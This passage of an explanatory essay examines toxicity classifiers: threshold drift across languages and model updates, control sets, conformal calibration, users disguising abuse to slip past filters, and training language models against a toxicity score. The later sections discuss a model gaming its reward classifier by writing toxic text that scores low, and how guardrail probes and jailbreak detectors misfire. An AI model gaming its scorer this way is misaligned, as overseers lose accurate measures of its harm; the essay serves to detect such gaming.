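Studies that compare countries can have the same error. Nogara and colleagues cite one that found German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones, and some of that difference may come from Perspective.

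Researchers can avoid comparing raw scores between languages. *From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) tested detoxification in nine languages and reported how far expected maximum toxicity fell relative to the original model in the same language. A fall from 0.37 to 0.23 counts as a 38% reduction. These percentages remain comparable if a language multiplies all scores by the same factor, but not if it adds a fixed amount. For example, a fall from 0.20 to 0.10 is a 50% reduction, but adding 0.085 to both scores makes it 35%. To decide which comments to remove, a platform instead needs a separate threshold for each language, set on harmless texts in that language.

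Even within one language, a threshold can flag more harmless text when the writers change. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts in a curated dataset. At those thresholds, one jailbreak detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users.

### Moving a threshold to another model

Teams leaving Perspective may need a threshold other than 0.7 for their new model. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) tested what happens when a threshold moves between models, using six models trained to decide when an assistant listening to a conversation should offer a hint. Keeping false alarms at 2% required thresholds from 0.205 to 0.725, depending on the model.

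Gemma-3-270M, which needed a threshold of 0.205, had a false alarm rate of only 1% at 0.255, so at 0.725 it would almost never offer a hint. SmolLM2-360M, which needed 0.725, reached a false alarm rate of 10% at 0.370, so at 0.205 it would interrupt constantly. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered a model's F1 by 28 points. Offering hints is a different task from finding toxic text, but toxicity classifiers differ even more in their training data and definitions, so their thresholds are unlikely to transfer any better.

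Updating a single model can do similar damage, and AUC, the usual measure of ranking quality, may not show it. If every score rises by the same amount, the texts stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, kept it fixed, and replaced the language model with an updated version.

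The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 tests. In the worst test, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUC fell by only 0.006. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, the same update raised the rate about fivefold, a smaller relative increase, as expected from the density rule.

Updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect. The false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old level, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%. AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A team that tracked AUC alone would have missed both failures.

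Most of the failures came from replacing a base model with its chat version. Updates to models already tuned for chat did less damage. But the two groups of tests also used different datasets and input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

### Pinning, control sets and resets

A team can catch most of these problems with a set of texts that never changes.

1. Pin the version. Request a dated model name, or download an open model and keep the files. Store the version, the date and, for a guard model, the exact prompt alongside every score.
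2. Build a frozen control set from the product's own traffic, with human labels. It should hold at least 1,000 harmless texts for each language and a few hundred toxic ones.
3. Rescore the control set on a schedule, such as once a week, and before every planned update. Most classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so if even twenty texts get clearly different scores, the vendor has probably changed the model.
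4. If the scores have changed, reset the threshold to the lowest value that keeps the false positive rate on the harmless control texts within its limit.
5. Check how many of the toxic control texts the new threshold catches, and mark the date of the change on every chart that uses the scores.

Shire and Kim tested this kind of reset with 1,000 stored harmless prompts. In all nine cases, it brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of the target (between 0.98% and 1.02% for a target of 1%). The reset doesn't restore the true positive rate if the classifier has become worse. After the worst update, the reset threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before.

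The control set should include harmless texts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the false positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only 17%, but the classifier flagged safe prompts that merely sound dangerous about 2.2 times as often. Testing only ordinary texts would have hidden most of that increase.

Counting the harmless control texts that score above the old threshold is enough to decide whether a shift matters. Across 156 combinations of update and network layer, this method detected 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between two sets of scores, detected 97% but raised a false alarm in almost half of the remaining cases. The density rule explains these false alarms, since the test also reacts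 to shifts far from the threshold, which don't change any verdicts.

A reset can't fix every change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared successive versions of language models that grade research proposals, and found changes of three kinds:

- The scores move up or down together. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 on weak and strong proposals alike, and a new threshold can correct most of such a shift.
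- The order changes. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but kinder to strong ones. A reset can still restore the false positive rate, but the classifier flags different texts, so the team has to rescore its old data before comparing years.
- The scores collapse. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. No threshold can separate them, and the team should keep the old version or use another model.

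Real updates mix these kinds of change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the grades became stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 control texts and by 0.73 on a larger pool. The two versions put 33% of the pool on different sides of the cut-off. Recalibrating on the control texts reduced this to 19%, and much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the two versions ranking texts differently.

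Zhang and Yang chose control texts that included clearly good and clearly flawed proposals, so the gap between 0.45 and 0.73 is a reason to draw control texts from real traffic. They found that about 24 well-chosen texts can be enough to tell which kind of change has happened. Setting a threshold for a 1% false positive rate takes far more texts, because only one harmless text in a hundred scores above it.

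Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers rescore a control set whenever they add a model. If the control set's scores change, maintainers should rescore every earlier model, and mark or remove those whose outputs they can't rescore.

A frozen control set also helps a team interpret a change in its published rate:

| | Flagged share of live traffic is steady | Flagged share of live traffic has changed |
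|---|---|---|
| Control scores are steady | No sign of a problem | The traffic has changed: label a fresh sample |
| Control scores have changed | Two changes may be cancelling out: reset and recount | Reset the threshold, then recount |

The texts in the control set don't change, so the team can't use them to check whether the classifier scores new slang correctly. The team therefore needs to label a fresh random sample from time to time and compare the classifier's error rates on the two sets.

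### Why a percentile of live traffic hides change

Some teams may prefer to skip the labelling and flag a fixed percentage of each day's traffic, such as the 2% with the highest scores. This percentile threshold adjusts automatically after every update. But the flagged share is then always 2%, whatever people write, so teams can't use it to tell whether toxicity is rising or falling.

In the previous section's example, 1% of the chatbot's replies were toxic and 2.78% were flagged. If a bad update raised the toxic share to 10%, a fixed threshold with the same error rates would flag 9.8% of replies, and the increase would prompt an investigation. A percentile threshold would still flag 2.78%, which could include at most 28% of the toxic replies even if every flag were correct. If the chatbot stopped writing toxic replies altogether, the percentile threshold would still flag 2.78% of its replies,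 all of them harmless.

Shire and Kim measured this effect after their model updates. They set the new threshold at the same percentile of scores as the old one, which worked well when 1% of prompts were harmful in both the old and new traffic. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the classifiers caught 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. At 25%, they caught 4% to 7%, so the rule fails most badly during a wave of abuse.

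A percentile cutoff makes sense when staff time is the limit. If moderators can read 500 comments a day, sending them the 500 highest-scoring ones is reasonable, but that number reflects the moderators' capacity. To track toxicity, the team still needs a fixed threshold or a labelled random sample.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

A team that resets its threshold from harmless control texts can get a formal guarantee with a small change to the rule. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply the method, known as conformal calibration, to classifiers that look for phishing and spam in email. For each new text, it compares the score with those of n harmless control texts:

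p = (1 + number of control texts with the same or a higher score) / (n + 1)

The system flags the text if p is at most the chosen limit α. With 999 control texts and a limit of 1%, it flags a text when nine or fewer of them score as high or higher.

A harmless new text has at most an α chance of being flagged if it and the control texts are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could swap places without changing the probabilities. The new text is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. Ties can only lower that chance. The scores don't have to be calibrated or follow a bell curve.

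The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so with a 1% limit, the system can't flag anything unless it has at least 99 control texts. More texts are better because the guarantee is an average over all the control sets a team might have drawn, and a larger set tends to keep the actual false positive rate closer to that average. With 999 texts and no ties, the actual rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of draws. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 texts. Labeling errors also matter because ten high-scoring toxic texts mislabeled as harmless in a set of that size can push the threshold above the score of every harmless text.

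The guarantee covers only harmless texts, so a system could meet the 1% limit and still miss most threats. The limit also applies to all harmless texts together, so the system could meet it while flagging 5% of the harmless texts in a dialect that makes up a tenth of the traffic. The value p is not the probability that a text is harmless, because it doesn't account for how common harmful texts are.

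Exchangeability fails when the traffic changes. Bista and colleagues calibrated a classifier on harmless emails from the Enron collection, and when they tested it on the SpamAssassin collection, the false positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. If the new harmless texts differ from the control texts by a total variation distance of ε, the limit on the false positive rate rises from α to α + ε. For example, if 3% of harmless comments are of a kind missing from the control set, a limit of 1% guarantees only that the rate stays below 4%.

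A new model version also breaks the guarantee, because the control scores come from the old one. Bista and colleagues advise freezing the new version, collecting fresh harmless texts and scoring them. Rescoring the stored texts takes less work, and it worked for Shire and Kim, whose stored and new prompts came from the same datasets. Rescoring works less well the more the traffic has changed since the team collected its control set.

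Even when the assumption holds, keeping the guarantee can mean missing more harmful content if the scores are coarse. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, both now superseded, for the probability that an email was phishing, Claude gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. For Claude, a threshold tuned in the usual way to a 1% false positive rate gave 4% on new emails. Conformal calibration lowered that rate to 0.8%, but the share of phishing emails caught also fell, from 94% to 88%.

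GPT-4o had no value that gave a false positive rate near the 1% limit, so the method had to use one that gave 0.1%, and the share caught fell from 89% to 56%. Averaging three runs with some randomness gave 105 different values and raised the share caught to 73%, at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Bista and colleagues would reject single-run GPT-4o for any use that requires a 1% limit.

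## Text reworded to cross the threshold

Writers can also shift scores on purpose. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 abusive posts a month, and its classifier flags 800 of them and no harmless ones. The forum starts warning writers before it publishes a flagged post, and the authors of 30% of the 800 reword their posts until they pass. The number of flagged posts falls from 800 to 560, but the amount of abuse depends on what those 240 authors changed:

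| What the 240 authors do | Flagged posts | Abusive posts |
|---|---|---|
| All remove the abuse | 560 | 760 |
| Half remove it, half disguise it | 560 | 880 |
| All disguise it | 560 | 1,000 |

The forum would report the same 30% improvement in each case. If all 240 disguise the abuse, the true positive rate drops from 0.8 to 0.56 and readers see as much abuse as before. Correcting the count with the old rate still gives too low a figure, since 560 / 0.8 is 700 abusive posts when there are 1,000.

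The usual checks don't detect this rewording. Every flagged post is still abusive, so precision stays at 100%, and a frozen control set keeps its old scores because the classifier hasn't changed.

### Misspellings

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) showed that small spelling changes could lower Perspective's scores for abusive sentences to the level of harmless ones. Later that year, the Coral Project's *toxic avenging* (2017) reported that the same methods no longer seemed to work.

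Jigsaw's researchers later tackled misspelling more generally with the byte-by-byte model. Lees and colleagues tested it on Civil Comments with 10% to 50% of the letters altered in ways that people might still be able to read. Every model they tried got worse as more letters were altered, but theirs declined the least. After they retrained it on comments with 30% of the letters altered, its AUC fully recovered, to 0.86. A small version of mT5, a Google model with a fixed vocabulary, recovered only to 0.845.

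The test probably understates the damage a determined writer can do, because these alterations were random, while someone trying to evade a filter keeps whichever change works. In December 2021, Jigsaw launched the new model only for ten newly added languages, so English-language forums didn't benefit at first.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) studies wording that people alter to avoid detection. It describes a trade-off in which heavier alteration makes a text harder for both classifiers and people to understand. Past a certain point, most recipients can no longer follow the message. That limits abuse aimed at a general audience, but it is less of an obstacle for a group whose members share a code.

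### Coded wording and antisemitism

*How toxic is antisemitism?* (Mihaljević and Steffen, 2023) measured how much coded wording and identity terms change Perspective's scores. The study used 3,642 German posts from the COVID-19 pandemic, about 3,200 from Telegram and 400 from Twitter. Nine researchers labelled the posts for antisemitism and for the writer's stance towards it. Most posts had only one annotator, but annotators agreed strongly on a separate sample of 445 texts (a kappa of 0.84).

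About 19% of the posts expressed or discussed antisemitism. Of these, 68% endorsed it, 24% criticised it, and the rest were neutral or unclear. The researchers distinguished three forms of antisemitism. Explicit antisemitism attacks Jews openly, while encoded antisemitism uses antisemitic stereotypes against supposed elites without mentioning Jews. Post-Holocaust antisemitism exploits the Holocaust for political ends, for example by equating pandemic rules with Nazi persecution.

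| Form of antisemitism | Share of these posts | Median identity attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 29% | 0.83 |
| Post-Holocaust | 29% | 0.63 |
| Encoded | 41% | 0.53 |
| None (all other posts) | | 0.33 |

Perspective scored even the encoded posts well above the rest, but a toxicity threshold of 0.5 would miss about a third of the explicit posts and more than half of the encoded ones.

Posts that criticised antisemitism scored higher than posts that endorsed it on every attribute tested except threat. In the same study, a sentence calling the Holocaust unique in its contempt for humanity scored 0.93 on identity attack, while a sentence denying that the Holocaust had happened scored 0.07. A moderator who removes posts above a threshold between those two scores would remove the first sentence and publish the second.

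The pair is striking, but the way the posts were collected complicates the comparison across the whole dataset. Most of the critical posts came from Twitter and nearly all of the endorsing ones from Telegram. The researchers also selected the tweets by searching for words related to antisemitism, and such words can raise a score by themselves.

They showed this by adding a single neutral hashtag, either "#Israel" or the German for "#Jews", to the end of 679 posts labelled as antisemitic. The share scoring above 0.5 on identity attack rose from 72% to 92% with the first hashtag and to 96% with the second. The share above 0.5 on toxicity rose from 49% to 57% and 68%, respectively. Scores changed most for short posts and hardly at all for posts of more than 2,000 characters. The 72% isn't a true positive rate, because the label also covered posts that criticise antisemitism. But a monitoring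 group that counts posts above 0.5 on identity attack would see an increase of up to a third if writers added one of these hashtags and changed nothing else.

Coded wording mostly lowered the scores. The researchers took 89 openly and approvingly antisemitic posts and replaced the words for Jews with one of three common code words. With the most effective one, the number of posts above 0.5 fell from 69 to 49 on toxicity and from 85 to 73 on identity attack. Another code word raised both numbers slightly, probably because it sounds negative itself. Most of the posts stayed above the identity attack threshold because the rest of the text was hostile too. Posts written in code from the start probably stay below the threshold more often, as the lower median score for encoded posts suggests.

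Mihaljević and Steffen cite research on far-right users who deliberately replaced slurs with innocuous words, partly to avoid detection by the systems Google was developing.

### Warnings before posting

Warnings also give ordinary commenters a reason to reword. Talk, the software described earlier, lets writers edit a comment after a warning. If the new version scores below the 0.8 threshold, Talk publishes it like any other comment, according to the Coral Project. A moderator sees it only if a reader reports it. The writer thus learns whether the change was enough.

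Coral allows writers only one edit per comment, to make the system harder to game, and shows the score only to moderators. But regular commenters can still learn what gets through, since they get another try with every new comment. Coral also argued that letting an unpleasant comment through is not a failure, because each toxic comment held for review improves the discussion. That is a fair standard for a moderation tool, but it doesn't justify using the number of flagged comments to measure abuse.

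An edit that brings a comment's score below the threshold can remove the abuse, keep it in another form, or change a comment that was harmless in the first place. The score falls in all three cases, so somebody has to read both versions to tell which one happened.

Two companies have published results from large experiments with such warnings. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, randomly assigned 219,052 Twitter users to see or not see a prompt before posting a reply that Twitter's own classifier rated as offensive. OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers, tested warnings based partly on Perspective with about 50,000 users and 400,000 comments, as described by Simon, in *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions*. Lang, in *Quality on the Open Web is on the Rise Thanks to “Nudges”*, adds figures from 1.9 million warnings in January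 2021. This is how people responded:

| Response | Twitter, 2021 | OpenWeb, 2020 | OpenWeb, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted it unchanged | 69% | 36% | 30% |
| Edited it | 22% | 34% | 33% |
| Gave up | 9% | 12% | 21% |
| Submitted it again | not reported | 18% | 16% |

OpenWeb's users probably edited more often because their comments could still be rejected, while Twitter let people post whatever they had written. OpenWeb thought the 16% to 18% who submitted the comment again were testing the feature, so a limit of one edit per comment doesn't stop people from experimenting.

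### What people changed

Katsaros and colleagues compared 100 of the edited tweets with the originals. They judged 37% less offensive, 3% more offensive, and 60% equally offensive. The 60% included 23% with no real change and 18% in which the writer had only masked a swear word. Outside raters, who saw only the edited versions of 1,113 tweets, found 34% of them not toxic, compared with 5% in an earlier sample of tweets that would have triggered the prompt. Editing therefore removed a good deal of abuse.

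Users who got the prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, or 5.80 per person instead of 6.20. Twitter counted these with the same classifier and threshold that triggered the prompts, so some of the drop could be offensive replies disguised to score below the threshold. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Users in the prompted group wrote an average of 1.94 tweets that triggered a prompt. If 22% of those were edited and 18% of the edits only masked a swear word, that makes about 0.08 masked tweets per person. Even if all of them scored below the threshold, they would explain only about a fifth of the drop of 0.40.

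The estimate leaves out people who learned from a prompt to mask their words in later tweets. The prompted group had 12.9% fewer users who wrote five or more tweets that would trigger the prompt. The researchers take this as a lasting change in behaviour, but users getting better at masking their words would produce the same figure. Replies to these tweets from people outside the experiment are stronger evidence of a real improvement. The share of those replies that were offensive was 5.8% lower when the original writer had been prompted, and the people replying had never seen a prompt, so they could not have learned from one to mask their words.

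OpenWeb's results are harder to interpret. Of the users who edited their comments, 54% avoided automatic rejection, although some of their comments still went to a moderator. *Can machines change human behavior?* (2020) reports that 45% of those who edited removed or replaced the toxic element and 8% rewrote the whole comment. The rest included people who disguised a word, changed the wrong part, or used the edit to complain about the warning.

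Even the categories counted as successes are defined loosely. In one of Simon's examples of a rewritten comment, the writer replaced a string of insults with a statement that the target was headed to hell. In an example of a replaced element, the writer removed a mild vulgarity from a complaint about Chinese exports that had contained no personal abuse. By January 2021, the share of edits that became permissible had risen to 58%. OpenWeb interprets the trend as evidence that users were learning, but they may have learned either to write more civilly or to avoid the filter. Lang acknowledges that the company still needed to assess what users intended.

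*RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that editing a comment to lower its toxicity score differs from editing it to seem less toxic to people. The researchers asked 50 people to make toxic comments less toxic. Each person edited four comments in an ordinary text box, then four more with a tool that showed a live toxicity score, highlighted the words that contributed to it and suggested replacements. Another 1,458 people rated the edited comments.

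The classifier still flagged 9.9% of the comments edited without the tool but only 2.4% of those edited with it, about three quarters fewer. Human raters, however, were more likely to call the comments edited with the tool toxic. About 60% of the comments in each set kept their original meaning.

These editors were following instructions, not trying to get abuse past a filter, but the tool drew their attention to single words when the problem was often the whole message. They always edited without the tool first, so tiredness may have affected the results with it, and people might edit their own comments differently. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to show writers a live score.

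### Outcomes counted with the same score

Many evaluations of moderation use the platform's own classifier to measure success. The Southeast Missourian, a US newspaper, assessed its comment-warning system by running its comments since 2016 through Perspective, the same classifier that triggered the warnings. Any comment that a reader had reworded to avoid a warning would count as an improvement.

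*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), a much larger study covering 412 million Facebook comments, has a milder version of this problem. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold for violence and incitement, and deleted those above a higher one. The researchers compared comments just above and just below each threshold, which were nearly alike except in how Facebook treated them.

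Users whose comments Facebook had deleted gradually went back to posting as much as before, but Facebook hid or deleted fewer of their later comments. The researchers conclude that deletion deterred these users from breaking the rules. Deletion could also have taught them what the classifier catches. Facebook can remove comments that score below the threshold if users report them, so the outcome doesn't depend on the score alone. The study also found less rule-breaking by other people in threads of up to 20 comments. Facebook gave those people no sign that it had deleted anything, so the deletion didn't teach them how to evade the classifier, and at least that part of the effect is probably an actual drop in rule-breaking.

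People can also reword comments to push a count up. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Introduce "Malicious Comment Index"*, the South Korean portal Naver planned to close comment sections that exceeded a set threshold on the index. A group that wants to silence a discussion could then post comments worded to score as high as possible.

### Finding reworded abuse

A platform can detect disguised posts by having people label a sample of those its classifier didn't flag. The sample can start just below the threshold, because a writer who edits a post until it passes may stop there. Suppose the forum at the start of this section flags posts above 0.8, and that before the warnings started, 2,000 posts scored between 0.7 and 0.8, 200 of them abusive. If all 240 disguised posts land in that range, the abusive share rises from 10% to about 20% (440 of 2,240). Labelling 300 posts from the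 range before the warnings start and 300 after would detect this increase about nine times in ten.

The 2017 tests on Perspective showed that some disguised posts' scores fall much further. If the 240 posts were scattered among 50,000 that score below 0.3, a random sample of 300 would contain only one or two of them. The platform should therefore store both versions of every edited post and send human reviewers a random tenth of the edited posts that pass, whatever their scores. Reviewers should judge whether the new version is still abusive before they see the old one, then decide what the edit changed.

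That sample misses writers who have learned to disguise abuse in their first drafts. To detect this, a platform can show warnings to a random half of its users, as Twitter did, and have people label random posts from both halves, whatever their scores. If a smaller share of posts is flagged among warned users but people label the same share abusive in both halves, the warnings have changed the wording without reducing the abuse.

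User reports take less work to collect, and readers make them without seeing the score. If flagged posts fall by 30% while reports about unflagged posts rise, a likely cause is that users are disguising toxic text. Steady reports are weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since readers don't report codes they fail to recognise. Groups can also report a post simply because they dislike its author. Barnoy (2026) notes that little research compares how users, a platform's AI and professional moderators judge the same comments. A team should have its own reviewers read a sample of the reported posts before treating reports as a measure of harm.

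Tests that change a post's wording but not its meaning can measure how vulnerable a classifier is before anyone exploits it. Testers take abusive posts that the classifier flags, have people reword them, and keep only the pairs in which readers familiar with the community find both versions equally hostile. The share of reworded posts that the classifier misses shows how much abuse rewording can hide. Reworded posts that their intended audience no longer understands should be left out, for the reason Fillies and colleagues give.

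The same test should include pairs with similar words and opposite meanings, such as an insult and its denial. When Hosseini and colleagues negated nine insulting sentences in 2017, Perspective still scored every negated version at 0.65 or higher. Making a classifier stricter about certain words might catch more disguised abuse, but it would also flag more people who object to the abuse. The team should keep the test pairs private and add new ones from the edits its reviewers find, because writers will switch to wording the old pairs don't cover.

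## Training and filtering models against the score

Developers who want a language model to write less toxic text can use a toxicity score at four points:

- Filtering training data: they drop documents that score above a threshold.
- Steering generation: while the model writes, a classifier or a second model shifts its word choices away from toxic wording.
- Rejecting outputs: the model writes several replies, and the system keeps the one with the lowest score or the first one below a threshold.
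- Reward: they train the model further and treat a low score as success.

In all four cases the score affects what the model writes, so it is no longer only a measurement. Training data is filtered once, before the model is trained, whereas using the score as a reward updates the model repeatedly, each time making text with low toxicity scores more likely.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Google's small Gemma-3-1B model to produce replies with lower toxicity scores. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The researchers scored the replies with a classifier from the makers of Detoxify and paired the lowest-scoring reply to each comment with the highest-scoring one. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to make the lower-scoring reply in each pair more likely relative to the other.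 On 100 new prompts, the share of replies scoring 0.5 or more fell from 23% to 11%. They used the same classifier to select the training pairs and evaluate the result, so some of the drop could come from replies that score lower without being less toxic.

### Why half of an extreme score can be error

A simple model shows how much of an improvement to believe. Let G be how harmless a reply really is, and let M be the classifier's estimate of it, which includes an error E:

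M = G + E

Manheim and Garrabrant use a model of this form for the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. Suppose that G and E are independent and that both follow bell curves with mean zero and the same variance. Now pick a reply with a very good estimate, M = m. Quality and error are equally variable, so either is as likely as the other to have produced the high value. They therefore have the same expected value, and because they add up to m, each must be m/2:

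expected G, given M = m, is m/2

Only half of the apparent harmlessness is real. In general, the real fraction is var(G) / (var(G) + var(E)), where G is true harmlessness and E is the classifier's error. With a third of the error variance, the fraction would be 75%.

The table applies this to rejecting outputs, where the system keeps the best-scoring of several replies. The unit is one standard deviation of G:

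| Replies to choose from | Apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

In this model, choosing from more replies always increases the real gain, but the developer has to halve the reported improvement to estimate it. The result is worse if the classifier's errors are rare but enormous, for example because it badly misscores a few odd wordings. Choosing from many replies will then turn up those wordings, and the best-scoring replies may be no better than average.

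### Rewarding a score or rewarding a pass

A developer who uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, has to decide what to reward. The reward can be continuous, so that every reduction in the score counts, or it can depend only on whether the reply scores below a threshold. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original model. The ideal result of such training is

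new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a model gives three kinds of reply to a hostile prompt about a minority group. The friendly replies score a little higher than the politely contemptuous ones because they name the group. With β = 0.1, training has these effects:

| Reply | Score | Before training | Reward is minus the score | Reward is 1 for scoring below 0.5 |
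|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.10 | 70% | 76% | 87.5% |
| Politely contemptuous | 0.02 | 10% | 24% | 12.5% |
| Openly insulting | 0.90 | 20% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Both rewards eliminate the open insults. The continuous reward also pushes the model from friendly replies towards contemptuous ones, because the contemptuous replies score 0.02 rather than 0.10 and so earn a slightly higher reward. The average score is lower than with the threshold reward (0.08 against 0.09), but 24% of the replies are toxic instead of 12.5%.

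A threshold has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't reward any improvement once a reply has passed. A mild insult that scores 0.45 gets the same reward as an apology that scores 0.01. A reasonable compromise is to stop rewarding lower scores once human labels no longer show a difference. If readers object equally often to texts scoring 0.02 and 0.10, both scores should get the same reward.

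### DeepMind's experiment of 2021

The most thorough test of what happens to a score under this kind of pressure is an old one. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, worked at DeepMind with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They combined three methods:

- They scored the training documents, a web collection called C4, with Perspective and removed those above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. This left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.
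- They rejected outputs with a separate classifier, based on Google's BERT model. The language model wrote up to four continuations and stopped at the first that scored below 0.01. If none did, the system kept the lowest-scoring one.
- They steered generation with PPLM, which adjusts a model's internal activations at each word to lower the toxicity that a small classifier predicts from them.

They graded the models with Perspective on RealToxicityPrompts. These are the toxicity probabilities, meaning the share of prompts with at least one flagged continuation in 25:

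| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Rejecting outputs | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and rejecting outputs | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Rejecting outputs worked better than the strictest training filter and didn't require throwing away 78% of the data, though it takes up to four times as much computation per reply. Without a prompt, the model that combined all three methods had a toxicity probability of 0.00, which leaves no room to measure further progress.

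For each setup, the researchers then had at least three annotators judge whether each of 300 continuations added to the toxicity of its prompt. High scores had become rare, so the researchers oversampled high-scoring texts and weighted the results to correct for this.

The average human toxicity rating also fell as the methods became stronger, largely in step with the average Perspective score. The sample included many low-scoring texts, so toxic text that Perspective missed would have raised the human average. This is good evidence that the methods made the model less toxic and didn't merely hide the toxicity from the classifier.

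The texts that still scored high were a different matter. Among continuations scoring above 0.75, the average Perspective score stayed at about 0.85 however strong the methods were, while the average human rating fell almost to zero for the strongest combinations. Most of the texts that Perspective still rated as very likely toxic were harmless. (For the combination of all three methods, the sample contained only three texts in the top score band.)

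Many of these false flags mentioned minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's outputs that scored above 0.5 and in 30.2% of those from the model trained with the strictest filter. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

### Fewer toxic texts or better disguises

Successful detoxification is one of two causes that can fill the flagged texts with false positives. Suppose it cuts a model's toxic outputs from 100 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. Before the change, the forum classifier from the first section (true positive rate 0.8, false positive rate 0.02) has a precision of 82%. Afterwards, it flags 4 toxic outputs and about 20 harmless ones, so its precision falls to 17%. This happens without any gaming, because most of the toxic outputs are gone and the classifier's error rates haven't changed.

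The other cause is gaming, where the model has learned to write toxic text that the classifier misses. Suppose that 40 outputs are still toxic, but the classifier catches only a tenth of them:

| | Toxic outputs | Flagged outputs | Precision | Toxic among unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before detoxification | 100 | 98 | 82% | 20 of 902 |
| After, without gaming | 5 | 24 | 17% | 1 of 976 |
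| After, with gaming | 40 | 23 | 17% | 36 of 977 |

The flagged outputs look the same in both cases, so a team has to read unflagged ones to tell the cases apart, as with reworded posts. In a random sample of 300 unflagged outputs, it would expect about 11 toxic ones if the model had gamed the score and probably none if it hadn't. The two causes can also occur together, so the team should also compare the true positive rate before and after training.

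Most of what Welbl and colleagues found fits the harmless explanation. Human-rated toxicity fell overall, which wouldn't happen if the model had only learned to disguise it. The share of flagged texts containing "gay" rose from 4.1% to 30.2%, but this could happen even if the number containing the word stayed the same, as long as the total number of flagged texts fell by about 86%. Their results for longer continuations imply a fall of roughly that size, assuming all prompts are equally risky.

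They also report that after the strictest filtering, the rank correlation between Perspective scores and human ratings within the highest-scoring band fell from 0.65 to 0.13 on toxic prompts. A correlation shrinks when nearly all the texts in a band are harmless and the human ratings hardly vary, so on its own this drop isn't evidence of gaming either. It does mean that lowering the remaining scores further would have done little for readers, and it could have made the model avoid harmless mentions of gay people.

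### Losses in text by and about minorities

Researchers use loss to measure what a model fails to learn because its training data was filtered. Loss is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. A higher loss means the model predicts the text less well.

Setting the filter at 0.05 raised the DeepMind model's loss to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%. Annotators found the filtered model's writing about as grammatical and comprehensible as before, so a team that judges quality by reading a few samples could easily miss the decline.

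Filtering harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). Filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Among the four ethnic groups tested, sentences about Hispanic Americans started with the lowest loss and had the largest increase. Tweets in African-American English were already harder for the model to predict than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. Perspective had scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned English tweets.

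The filter thresholds made this worse. Jigsaw recommended thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 for moderation. A threshold of 0.05 also removes text that the classifier scores as very probably harmless, and Jigsaw focused its efforts to reduce bias on higher scores.

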